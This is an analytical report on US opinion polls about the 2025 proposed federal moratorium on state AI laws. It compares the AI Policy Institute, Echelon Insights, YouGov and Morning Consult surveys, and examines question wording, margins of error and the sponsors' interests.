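# The AI Policy Institute's 2025 polling on the proposed federal ban on state AI laws

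## The proposed ban and the organisation that polled on it

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision. Known as the moratorium, it was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides or blocks state law. Several organisations polled voters about the moratorium while Congress was considering the bill, reportedly including the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a research and polling group that favours public oversight of AI. AIPI reportedly found that voters of both parties opposed the moratorium, but searches have found no AIPI release, question wording or results for that poll.

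### What the ban covered

The moratorium was one subsection of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*, placed after a $500 million appropriation for AI at the Department of Commerce. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term was so broad that it could include a formula for pricing insurance. It covered any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision.

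The bill exempted state laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and procurement for it. It also allowed states to apply general laws to AI if they treated comparable non-AI systems the same way, and to charge reasonable, cost-based fees. The drafters joined these tests with "and", so read literally, a law had to pass all of them to be exempt, and very few laws would. The bill also exempted any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty.

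Senator Maria Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, listed what she expected to fall. Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and an opponent of the ban, so hers is a broad reading, but it is specific:

- Colorado's law requiring reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and California's requirement that developers disclose their training data
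- the right to opt out of automated profiling, which 17 states had written into their privacy laws
- civil suits by people depicted in sexually explicit deepfakes (criminal laws on the same images would have survived)
- civil penalties for undisclosed deepfakes in political advertising
- rules on how state agencies buy and use commercial AI

She thought it only possible that the ban would cover laws protecting performers from AI copies of their voices, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. It was also unclear whether the ban would cover state privacy laws. Steve Elkins, the Minnesota legislator who wrote that state's privacy law, told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that the ban would probably cover the law's profiling provisions, even though they never mention AI. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, expected state privacy laws to survive. States could still have passed new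 AI laws during the ten years, but Cantwell observed that they would have had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce.

### The case for it and the case against

Supporters wanted to avoid a patchwork of fifty sets of rules for products that companies sell in every state. They had some grounds for concern. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, cited a count of more than 1,000 AI bills filed in state legislatures that year, with at least 75 measures adopted or enacted in 28 states and the Virgin Islands. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made a constitutional argument in remarks carried by Fortune (2025), saying that AI crosses state borders and that interstate commerce is a federal matter. Business groups argued that a patchwork would hurt small firms most, as the US Chamber of Commerce did in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's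 *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told IAPP that companies had learned to manage differing state privacy laws because those laws share underlying concepts, but he doubted that AI laws would be as consistent.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee and led the Senate effort to pass the ban, said on CNBC that fifty sets of rules would drive AI development abroad and cause America to "lose the AI race to China". The endorsers his committee gathered repeated the claim but did not estimate how much it costs to comply with state laws, or how much development those costs would move abroad.

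Opponents answered that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws it would block. "There's nothing to fall back on," Tom Kemp, head of California's privacy agency, told IAPP. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican legislator who had just carried an AI law through the Texas House, also said Congress was still a long way from protecting his constituents. A group of 260 state lawmakers from both parties and all fifty states wrote to Congress on June 3 to oppose the ban. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the tech industry, told Tuquero that a ten-year ban would also stop states from acting on harms nobody had yet identified.

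Much of this disagreement is about whether Congress would use the pause to write national rules. The National Retail Federation and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defended the pause as time to write good ones. If Congress did so, the gap in regulation would be short. But the House text set no national standard and no deadline for writing one, and it would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for the full ten years whether or not Congress acted. A pollster who asks about replacing state laws with a national standard is therefore asking about a different proposal.

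### Three versions in six weeks

The moratorium also changed as it moved, and a poll tests only the version it describes.

On May 22, the House voted 215 to 214 for the first version to pass either chamber. IAPP reported that shortly before the vote, the drafters had limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and added the exemption for criminal penalties.

The ban had to be rewritten again to comply with Senate procedure. Budget reconciliation lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority, but the Byrd rule bars provisions that do not affect the budget or, according to the Center for American Progress, affect it only incidentally. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), and Republicans held 53 seats.

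Cruz responded on June 5 with new text that tied the ban to broadband funding. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42 billion federal fund for extending internet access, and denied BEAD money to states that did not comply with a ten-year moratorium. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the whole amendment, which dropped the exemption for criminal penalties and kept the flat prohibition on enforcement alongside the funding condition. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wondered whether keeping the prohibition was a drafting error.

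A revision on June 25 renamed the ban a "temporary pause". Cruz's side described the pause as voluntary in the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, saying that a state that took none of the new $500 million would have no obligations. Cantwell replied that the wording put all $42.45 billion at risk. Bullock and Arnold (2025) were closer to Cantwell's view in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. They thought the text would let the Commerce Department take back all of a state's broadband money if the state accepted any of the new funds and then broke the moratorium, even by accident. They also thought that companies could probably sue to block state laws directly, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary grant condition. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, nonetheless found that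 the provision complied with it.

The third version of the ban lasted about two days. On Sunday, June 29, Cruz agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had criticised the ban, to cut it to five years and make room for state laws on child safety and on artists' names, voices and likenesses. Those laws would survive only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that this condition probably defeated the purpose of the exemption, since a law like the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* was more favourable, arguing that the deal simply named some kinds of general law that were already exempt. Blackburn's office then confirmed to Axios (2025) that the deal was off.

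The dates of the polls matter because the proposal changed. Respondents who said in May that they opposed a ten-year ban were answering about the House text. Many of them would probably have disliked the June versions too, but their answers don't measure opinion on a funding condition that states could in principle refuse, or on a five-year pause with room for child-safety laws.

### Who AIPI is

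The AI Policy Institute, founded and led by executive director Daniel Colson, describes itself as an independent research organisation. It also takes a position on AI policy. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, a release on two polls from early 2026, it states its purpose as educating policymakers and the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI", to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its sister advocacy organisation, the AI Policy Network, builds support for a policy agenda on advanced AI. The two work closely, and the quotation in the release is from Mark Beall, the Network's president of government affairs, who refers to "our polling".

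AIPI's stake in the issue does not make its numbers wrong. Advocacy groups commission a good deal of issue polling, and many publish enough for others to check it. But an interested sponsor chooses the questions, their wording, and which results to put first in the press release. AIPI writes and fields its own questionnaires, so the full wording matters more than it would for a pollster with no stake in the answer.

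### How it polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) documents its method best in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The method described below is the one AIPI used in 2026. The 2025 poll on the moratorium may have used a different method, and only that poll's own documents could show whether it did.

AIPI uses the supplier Cint Exchange to reach respondents from opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take online surveys. It then weights the answers to match its targets for likely voters on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. If the sample has too few people without a degree, for example, their answers count for slightly more. AIPI also includes attention checks in the questionnaire and gives less weight to anyone who fails them, whereas some pollsters drop those people. The two polls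 from early 2026, which covered ten contested House districts and eight states respectively, used the same weighting variables and handled attention checks the same way.

Most of the June 2026 policy questions, including one on state AI laws, were forced choices between stated positions. AIPI says it paired each option with the strongest objection to it. Responses to such questions can depend heavily on the alternative offered, as AIPI's own results on data centres show. Support for an identically worded ban on local data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

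To support its use of these panels, AIPI cites a 2023 check in which it paid YouGov, a large and established online pollster, to ask the same target population a set of its questions in identical words. AIPI reports that the results "tracked closely across items", which is useful evidence that its supplier was not producing odd samples at the time. But the report gives no item-by-item comparison, and YouGov also draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, so the two surveys could agree and still share an error. The check also could not test the questions themselves, since both surveys used AIPI's wording.

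### What the margin of error covers

The June 2026 survey reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, which is larger than its sample size alone would suggest. For a simple random sample, the margin at 95% confidence for a result near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,007) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

Weighting probably explains why AIPI's reported margin of 4.2 points is larger than the 3.1 points given by the simple formula, though AIPI does not show its calculation. Counting some answers more than others reduces a sample's precision. AIPI's 1,007 interviews gave about the same precision as interviews with 545 randomly chosen people (1,007 × (3.1 / 4.2)² is roughly 545). The early 2026 polls show a similar gap. AIPI reports a margin of 2.4 points for the poll with 2,830 respondents, where the simple formula gives 1.8, and 2.1 points for the one with 3,969, where the formula gives 1.6.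 AIPI deserves credit for reporting the larger figure, since many pollsters report the simple one.

Results by party are much less precise than those for the whole sample. The June survey included about 339 Republicans. The simple formula gives a margin of 5.3 points for this group, or about 7 if weighting reduces precision as much as it does for the whole sample. The margin on the gap between Republicans and a group of similar size is about 10 points for results near 50%. These margins matter for any claim that "voters of both parties" opposed the moratorium, because 65% opposition among Republicans would be safe evidence of a majority but 53% would not.

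Both margins cover only random sampling error, and they assume that the panel behaves like a random sample once weighted. They leave out error from who chooses to join a panel. People who take online surveys for a reward may use AI more than their neighbours, or trust technology companies more or less, and weighting on five characteristics corrects for these differences only as far as those characteristics capture them. AIPI can adjust the share of older women without degrees in its sample, but it has to assume that those who signed up think like those who did not. A bigger sample from the same panels would shrink the reported margin but would not reduce this error.

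## Polls that asked voters directly about the ten-year ban

Nobody can check AIPI's reported finding of opposition to the ban in both parties, because its 2025 poll has no traceable release, toplines (the published overall results) or press coverage. It is also unclear whether most Republicans opposed the ban or whether Republican opponents only outnumbered supporters.

An AIPI poll on the ban might be expected in Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, a list the consumer advocacy group compiled in late 2025 while it was fighting preemption. The list includes five AIPI polls, from August 2023 to January 2025, but the only poll under its preemption heading is from another firm, Echelon Insights. The latest AIPI poll listed dates from four months before the House vote and was about government approval of advanced models. This is only weak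 evidence that AIPI published no poll on the ban, because the list also omits a June 2025 poll by the Institute for Family Studies.

The only traceable AIPI question on state AI laws is from June 2026. It offered three positions and did not mention a ten-year ban, so its results cannot replace the missing 2025 figures. The evidence from the weeks of the Senate fight comes from two other polls. Each named one proposal and asked respondents whether they supported or opposed it.

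### Echelon Insights, May 2025

Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters from May 20 to May 22, the day the House passed the bill. It found that 59% opposed the moratorium and 25% favoured it. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media, the poll's sponsor, announced the results in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). The field dates and the 3.4-point margin of error come from a McClatchy news report, Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*.

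Neither account quotes the question. Common Sense Media paraphrased it as asking whether the budget bill should include a ten-year preemption of state AI rules. If the paraphrase is close to the actual wording, respondents were judging the budget bill as well as the ban, so Democrats who disliked President Trump's bill had a second reason to oppose the ban, and Republicans who liked the bill had a reason to accept it.

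The Republican result is a clear lead for opposition, though not a clear majority. Neither account gives the number of Republicans, but if they made up about a third of the sample, or 340 people, the margin of error on the 19-point gap is

1.96 × √((0.50 + 0.31 − 0.19²) / 340) ≈ 0.094, or 9.4 points.

Weighting would raise that to 10 points or so, still well short of 19. The 50% figure itself could easily be 46% or 54%.

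Common Sense Media, which rates media for families and campaigns on children's safety online, opposed the ban before the poll began. On May 12, eight days before the first interview, it accused the House committee of putting industry ahead of children in its *Statement on House Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation for 10 Years* (2025). It also led a coalition of 77 organisations that asked congressional leaders to reject the ban. Its interest in children shaped the questionnaire, which also asked whether respondents worried about children seeing sexualised AI content (93% did). The release does not give the order of the questions, but if that one came before the question on the ban, respondents would have had child safety in mind when they answered.

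### YouGov, June and November 2025

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a conservative research group, published its question in full. On June 18, YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". In *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, IFS reported that 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were not sure.

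Unlike Echelon's question, this one did not mention the budget bill. Trump voters still opposed the ban by more than 20 points, close to the 19-point gap among Echelon's Republicans, so dislike of the bill probably does not explain much of the overall result. Trump voters were also more likely than Harris voters to be unsure. Support was 18% to 20% in every income bracket, while opposition reached 67% among people with family incomes of $120,000 or more. Poorer respondents were less opposed mainly because more of them were unsure.

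By June 18, Senator Cruz had tied the ban to broadband funding. IFS explained this condition in its article but left it out of the poll question, so its respondents, like Echelon's, judged a ten-year ban with no funding condition. IFS also noted in the article that its scholars had criticised the provision, even in its latest form, for leaving families exposed to predatory technology.

The Institute for Family Studies commissioned another YouGov poll in November, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise showed interest in attaching preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. According to the institute's *Poll*, YouGov asked respondents whether they supported or opposed Congress using "a military spending bill" to block state regulation of AI. Overall, 57% were opposed, 19% were in favour and 24% were unsure. Harris voters opposed it by 70% to 14%, and Trump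 voters by 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure.

The article claimed majorities "across parties", but 43% of Trump voters is not a majority. In June, voters aged 18 to 34 opposed the ban by more than 7 to 1, which IFS called "incredible". In November, the same age group opposed the provision by 61% to 22%, or less than 3 to 1, although the overall result had barely changed. A sample of 763 contains few people under 35, so when one side of a ratio is very small, a handful of different answers can change it a great deal.

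The overall result moved by only two points between June and November, even though the second question dropped the ten-year limit and named a different kind of bill. IFS concluded that voters had not changed their minds, and that may be right. But both questions asked about blocking states from regulating AI, and respondents may have been reacting mainly to that idea. If so, the polls measured a general dislike of federal interference more than opinion of either bill.

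### How much the wording mattered

Echelon's poll shows the effect of framing, meaning the way that wording, alternatives and earlier information shape answers. The same survey that found 59% opposed to the ban also asked people to agree or disagree with several statements, and the Mahoning Matters report gives the text of three:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI is exciting but risky, and "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade" | 81% | 11% |
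| Congress should not ban states from making or enforcing their own laws on children's safety and privacy online | 81% | 12% |
| Making laws about technology is a right of the states, which Congress should leave alone | 77% | 13% |

Agreement with the "sidelines" statement was 22 points higher than opposition to the ban. Among Republicans, 78% agreed with the statement and 50% opposed the ban, a difference of 28 points.

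If every respondent answered both questions, at least 6% of the sample both supported the ban and agreed with the statement, because the 25% who supported the ban and the 81% who agreed add up to 106%. The same calculation gives an overlap of at least 9% among Republicans, or nearly three in ten of those who supported the ban.

The wording helps explain the difference. The statement opens with a remark about excitement and risk that almost anyone could accept, then describes the ban as forcing states to the sidelines, and gives no reason for having a ban. People also tend to agree with survey statements, whatever the subject. The statement about children's safety has a further problem, since a person could want an exception for child-safety laws and still favour preempting the rest. The 59% is the better measure of opinion on the moratorium, but the sponsor preferred the larger number. In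 mid-June, Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* cited the "sidelines" result as evidence that voters had serious concerns about the ban.

IFS's own polls contain a similar jump. When IFS asked about preemption directly, the ratio was 3 to 1 both times. In September 2025 it asked whether Congress should prioritise making AI chatbots safer for children or passing legislation to advance and subsidise the AI industry, and respondents chose children's safety by 9 to 1. IFS counts this as one of its three polls on preemption, but the result mostly reflects how few people would put industry subsidies ahead of children's safety.

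### Whether the sponsors' views explain the results

Every sponsor of these polls opposed the ban. So did Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that commissioned a survey of 2,257 likely voters on November 24 and 25. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, identified the pollster as Tavern Research. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the sponsors' views influenced the results.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on a later survey, the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) acknowledged that it had publicly warned against preemption several times and said it had tried to word every question neutrally. The June 2025 question is short enough for readers to check its neutrality themselves. It specifies the action, the target and the length of time, and gives no argument for either side. "Block" is harsher than "pause", but it fairly describes a flat prohibition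 on enforcement.

The better reply is that different pollsters got similar results:

| Sponsor and pollster | Proposal in the question | Against blocking states | For blocking states | Unsure or no answer | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, Echelon Insights, May 2025 | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | 59% | 25% | about 16% | 50% to 31% against |
| Institute for Family Studies, YouGov, June 2025 | Ten-year ban | 55% | 18% | 27% | Against by more than 20 points |
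| Institute for Family Studies, YouGov, November 2025 | Ban in a military spending bill | 57% | 19% | 24% | 43% to 25% against |
| Demand Progress, Tavern Research, November 2025 | Bill to stop states passing AI laws | 52% | 35% | 12% | 47% to 41% against |

The four-point difference in opposition between the May and June polls is within sampling error. In all four polls, more people opposed blocking the states than supported it, and the same was true among Republicans or Trump voters.

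The Demand Progress survey is the least favorable to opponents of preemption. Its question, printed in Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), described a bill in Congress and had respondents choose between two statements, that states should or should not be allowed to make their own AI laws. Opposition to blocking the states was 5 points lower than in YouGov's poll from the same month, support was 16 points higher, and far fewer people were unsure. The samples and the descriptions of the bill also differed, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that many people who say "not sure" to a support-or-oppose question would lean towards preemption if a pollster spelled out both positions.

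Respondents answered five other questions before the one on states, including whether they trusted AI companies to put safety first (70% did not) and whether big technology companies had too much influence over AI policy (78% thought so). If these questions had any effect, they should have made preemption less attractive, yet 35% still chose it. Republicans were close to evenly split on this wording. Their 6-point preference for state laws is within the margin of error if they made up about a third of the sample.

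Agreement between pollsters does not rule out selective publication. Advocacy groups can withhold unhelpful results, so the published polls may be the ones that pleased their sponsors. This could have exaggerated the opposition, but it is unlikely to have reversed the direction of the results, because the first three polls found gaps of 34 to 38 points, far too large to come from a lucky sample. Getting the opposite result would probably have required a different kind of question.

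### What a support-or-oppose question leaves out

These polls are good evidence that more voters disliked the ban than liked it, overall and within each party, but much weaker evidence of how much voters cared. In June, 36% of IFS's respondents said they strongly opposed the ban and only 7% strongly supported it, but respondents can easily choose "strongly" on a subject that a survey has just raised. When Echelon asked whether the provision affected support for the budget bill, 52% said it made them less likely to support the bill and 15% said more likely. Some of the 52% presumably already opposed the bill for other reasons.

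Demand Progress asked respondents how they would react if their own member of Congress supported a bill blocking state AI laws. Of those polled, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for that member, 30% said more likely and 25% did not know. Opponents had a smaller lead here than in any of the first three polls on the ban itself, and people are poor at predicting which issues will decide their vote.

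Neither IFS nor Common Sense Media reported how many respondents had heard of the moratorium before the interview. IFS wrote that Americans were unaware of it when the House passed it, which is plausible, but gave no figures. Most respondents were probably forming an opinion on the spot from one sentence, which left out that states could still apply general laws to AI and that the House bill offered no national rules in exchange. The first fact might have reduced opposition, and the second might have increased it.

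Voters can oppose the ban without favouring any particular alternative. In Echelon's poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, and 53% trusted state and local leaders more to do it well, while 15% trusted Washington more. A respondent could hold both views and still want federal law to prevail where it conflicts with state law. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that a Fox News poll that December found that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to AI but that there was little agreement on who should regulate it.

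AIPI's June 2026 question shows how much a single "oppose" can conceal. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the three positions it offered:

| Position | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation | 50% | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| States should be allowed to set their own AI regulations | 20% | 19% | 20% | 22% |
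| States should not be allowed to regulate AI | 16% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 13% | 18% |

In its report on the survey, the AI Policy Institute added the first two rows and concluded that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. Adding the first and third rows is just as legitimate, and gives 66% who would let federal law replace state rules either at once or when Congress acts. Both totals include the half of the sample who chose the middle view in the first row. These people would have had good reason to oppose a ten-year ban with no federal standard in 2025, but many of them might have supported a national standard. This helps to explain how TechNet (2025), a technology industry group, could report in the same month as the first YouGov poll that 76% of voters preferred a single national policy.

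## Polls that made voters choose between national and state rules

A Morning Consult poll for TechNet, run on June 3 and 4, 2025, found that 76% of voters preferred a single national AI policy. Two weeks earlier, an Echelon Insights poll for Common Sense Media had found 59% opposed to the ten-year ban, and two weeks after TechNet's poll, a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies found 55% opposed. Voters are unlikely to have changed their minds twice in a month. The results more likely differ because Morning Consult asked about something else. Its respondents chose between national and state policy, and no question mentioned stopping states from enforcing their laws.

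### The question and what came before it

TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) prints the questions in order. Morning Consult interviewed 2,065 registered voters online and asked them to pick the better of two options, while allowing that neither might be quite right:

- "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence"
- "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence"

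The national policy won by 71% to 29%. Morning Consult gave the same people the same choice again at the end of the survey, "after learning more", and the national policy won by 76% to 24%. TechNet (2025) gave only the second result in its press release.

Most of what respondents learned in between favoured a national policy. Morning Consult told them that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year and asked whether this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China. Respondents then rated five statements about startups, foreign competition and the burden of 50 sets of laws. The only argument for the states was one sentence in a later question about startups, saying that some people find federal regulation too slow and want states to lead. The survey did not mention deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination or any other harm that state laws address.

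The information changed very few people's answers. The weighted number choosing the national policy rose from 1,473 to 1,561, an increase of 4.3 percentage points, or five when the percentages are rounded. Having to choose between national and state rules therefore contributed more to the 76% result than the information did.

The first result was not a neutral baseline either, because respondents had already heard a reason to prefer the national option and none to prefer the state one. Just before making the choice, they had said how concerned they were that adversaries like China could be winning the AI race, and whether a single national standard was important "so that America can set standards for the rest of the world". 63% agreed that it was.

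### No way to say "don't know"

Neither asking of the question offered a "don't know" option, although most other items in the survey did. On the statement about setting standards for the world, 22% took it. If the same share had declined to choose between national and state policy, and the rest had split as they did, the first result would have been

0.713 × 0.78 ≈ 0.56 for national policy, and 0.287 × 0.78 ≈ 0.22 for state policies.

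A lead of 56% to 22% is still large, so the missing option probably inflated the majority but did not create it. An older California poll that offered "don't know" also found a majority for federal policy. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) asked 1,005 likely voters whether policies for safe AI development were best addressed at the federal or the state level, and 51% chose federal, 25% chose state and 24% were unsure. Some of the federal lead may reflect the question's placement immediately after a hostile description of a state AI bill, which the California Chamber of Commerce, the poll's promoter, was fighting at the time.

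### A "development policy" is not a ban

Many respondents probably took "development policy" to mean rules for companies that build AI models, and some may have taken it to mean a plan to promote the industry. The moratorium covered much more, including state laws on how employers, insurers and political campaigns use AI. In a January 2026 survey by the Institute for Family Studies, 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate how businesses and households use AI. The sponsor opposes preemption, and "free to regulate" is an appealing phrase. Still, the result does not contradict TechNet's, because a voter can want Washington to set rules for building models and also want the state to decide whether an employer may use one to reject job applicants.

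The state option was also worded unattractively, since "mandating" sounds heavier than "setting" and "50 individual states" describes the most fragmented outcome possible. Respondents could not choose a mix of state and federal rules, although 73% of Echelon's respondents had wanted both levels of government to regulate AI.

The most important difference from the moratorium is that TechNet's winning option included a national policy, which the House bill lacked. TechNet also found that 70% agreed national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", which is hard to reconcile with a flat ban on enforcing state AI laws.

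Many voters must have both favoured a national policy and opposed the ban. If 71% favoured a national policy and 55% opposed the ban, at least 26% did both, because the two figures add up to 126%. If the lower estimate of 56% is used for national policy, the minimum is 11%. These minimums are rough because they combine different samples, and the true overlap could be much larger.

TechNet also overstated one result in its summary. Morning Consult asked whether states and localities "may not have the knowledge and capacity" to spot security weaknesses and should leave national security standards for AI to others, and 69% of voters agreed. TechNet reported in its press release that these voters believe state and local governments do not have that knowledge or capacity, but some of them may only have been agreeing that national security is a federal job.

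### The November repeat

Morning Consult repeated the survey with 1,978 registered voters on November 22 to 24, 2025. According to TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), respondents chose the national policy by 71% to 29% when first asked and by 75% to 25% when asked again. Before the first choice, they heard slightly more about foreign competition than respondents had in June, and the result was the same.

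That month, YouGov found that voters opposed blocking states from regulating AI by 57% to 19%, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*. Neither the TechNet result nor the YouGov result had changed much since June, so sampling error is unlikely to explain them. They appear to conflict because the questions were worded differently.

TechNet's November survey also tested a small change in wording. Half the sample read that individual states should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, and 17% disagreed. The other half read the same statement about "large states like California or Texas", and 23% disagreed. Naming the states seems to have made the statement slightly less persuasive, though TechNet may have expected it to alarm people.

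### What if Congress does nothing?

TechNet's question didn't mention that Congress might write no rules of its own, but an AIPI poll in California had raised that possibility in September 2024. According to *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 47% of likely voters thought California should take the lead on regulating AI if Congress did not act. Another 34% thought only the federal government should handle it, to avoid a patchwork of confusing state laws.

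A month earlier, Rosenblatt had found a two-to-one preference for federal policy in the same state. Both samples had about 1,000 likely voters. The surrounding questions and the sponsors' interests differed, so the premise about Congress may not explain the whole reversal. It probably explains a good part of it, because someone who thinks the federal government is best placed to handle AI has no reason to object to a state law while the federal government is doing nothing.

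### AIPI's three positions

In AIPI's June 2026 national survey, half of respondents said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation. Another 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would bar them from regulating.

In its report on the survey, the AI Policy Institute described the 20% as wanting states to set their own rules "indefinitely", a word that does not appear in the question. According to the institute's toplines, the option did not specify how long state rules should last or what should happen if Congress acted, so some of the 20% may well have been willing to accept federal law overriding state law later.

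AIPI's total of 70% for state authority and the rival total of 66% for federal control, now or later, both include the middle group. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) allow the same sums for smaller groups:

| Group | States may regulate, at least until Congress acts | States may not regulate, now or once Congress acts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 66% |
| Democrats | 73% | 70% |
| Republicans | 67% | 67% |
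| Independents | 70% | 59% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 62% | 56% |
| Aged 65 and over | 72% | 74% |

Among Republicans the two sums are equal, and among the oldest voters the federal one is slightly larger.

The 70% sum is the better guide to opinion in June 2026 on a ban like the 2025 moratorium, with no federal legislation in place, though it doesn't measure what voters thought a year earlier. The 66% sum is more relevant to a bill that replaces state laws with national rules.

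Even then, 66% is probably too high. "Until Congress passes federal legislation" suggests that state authority would end, but a respondent could have imagined a federal law setting a minimum that states may exceed. The distinction matters in Congress, where a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which opposes preemption. AIPI's question could not separate people who wanted a federal minimum from people who would accept a federal limit on what states can require.

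AIPI also called preemption "the weakest proposal tested", but its own results contradict this. Only 8% chose no regulation of AI systems over required safeguards, and 6% chose data centres without AI rules over data centres with them. Preemption's 16% also came from a three-way choice, so it is not comparable with support in a two-way one. When Demand Progress offered only two positions in November 2025, 35% said states should not be allowed to make their own AI laws.

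### How far the alternative can move an answer

AIPI varied the alternative for a ban on more powerful AI as well as for the local data centre ban:

| Proposal | Alternative offered | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ban new data centres locally | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% |
| Ban new data centres locally | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research shows it is safe | No regulation | 63% |
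| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research shows it is safe | Required safeguards | 21% |

The crosstabs show that essentially all respondents answered every version, unlike in the split-sample experiments mentioned in AIPI's methodology, where different people see different wordings. Differences between groups therefore cannot explain the shifts, and at least 19% of respondents must have dropped the data centre ban when the alternative improved. However, respondents had already answered one version when they saw the next, which may have exaggerated the contrast. The safeguards on data centres could also include help for displaced workers, so safety rules alone may not account for the 19 points.

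AIPI interpreted the 63% support for a ban on more powerful AI as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That interpretation is sensible and applies equally to TechNet's poll, where some of the 76% were probably rejecting fifty separate mandates more than calling for federal control. AIPI did not test the option most relevant to preemption, a national standard with strong safety rules that overrides state law. The data centre results suggest that this option would win far more than 16%.

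### Criticism of AIPI's wording

Searches found neither a 2025 AIPI poll on the moratorium nor any published criticism of one. The dispute they did find over AIPI's wording was in 2024, about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. AIPI acknowledged "criticism of past public opinion research" on the bill, without naming the critics, and responded by writing a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation.

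The joint poll found 62% support and 25% opposition. AIPI's three earlier polls on the bill had found support of 59%, 65% and 70%, according to The American Prospect, so a majority still supported the bill with Ball involved. Ball's involvement may have made the poll fairer to opponents, though. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024), from July, included in its case against the bill the charge that supporters were "fear mongering". After reading both sides, 57% agreed more with supporters and 16% with opponents. The September version gave opponents more substantial arguments, including the risk of concentrating power in a few AI companies, and 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. Two months of campaigning could also have contributed to the change.

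Much of the public anger in that dispute was about the Chamber's poll. In the question before his item on federal and state policy, Rosenblatt told respondents that SB 1047 could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out orders from "state bureaucrats". Given that description, 46% opposed the bill and 28% supported it. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million to train a model. It also quoted an unnamed Democratic strategist who called the Chamber's question "really badly biased" and AIPI's "a much fairer question". Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* presents the joint poll as a response to the Chamber's, but AIPI presented it as a response to criticism of polls that favoured the bill.

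In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes restrictions on technology, accused Blue Rose Research of relying on "leading questions and false choices" in its AI polling. The criticism was not aimed at AIPI, but it is a useful test for any poll on preemption. TechNet's poll is open to the same criticism because it asked voters to choose between one national policy and fifty state ones.

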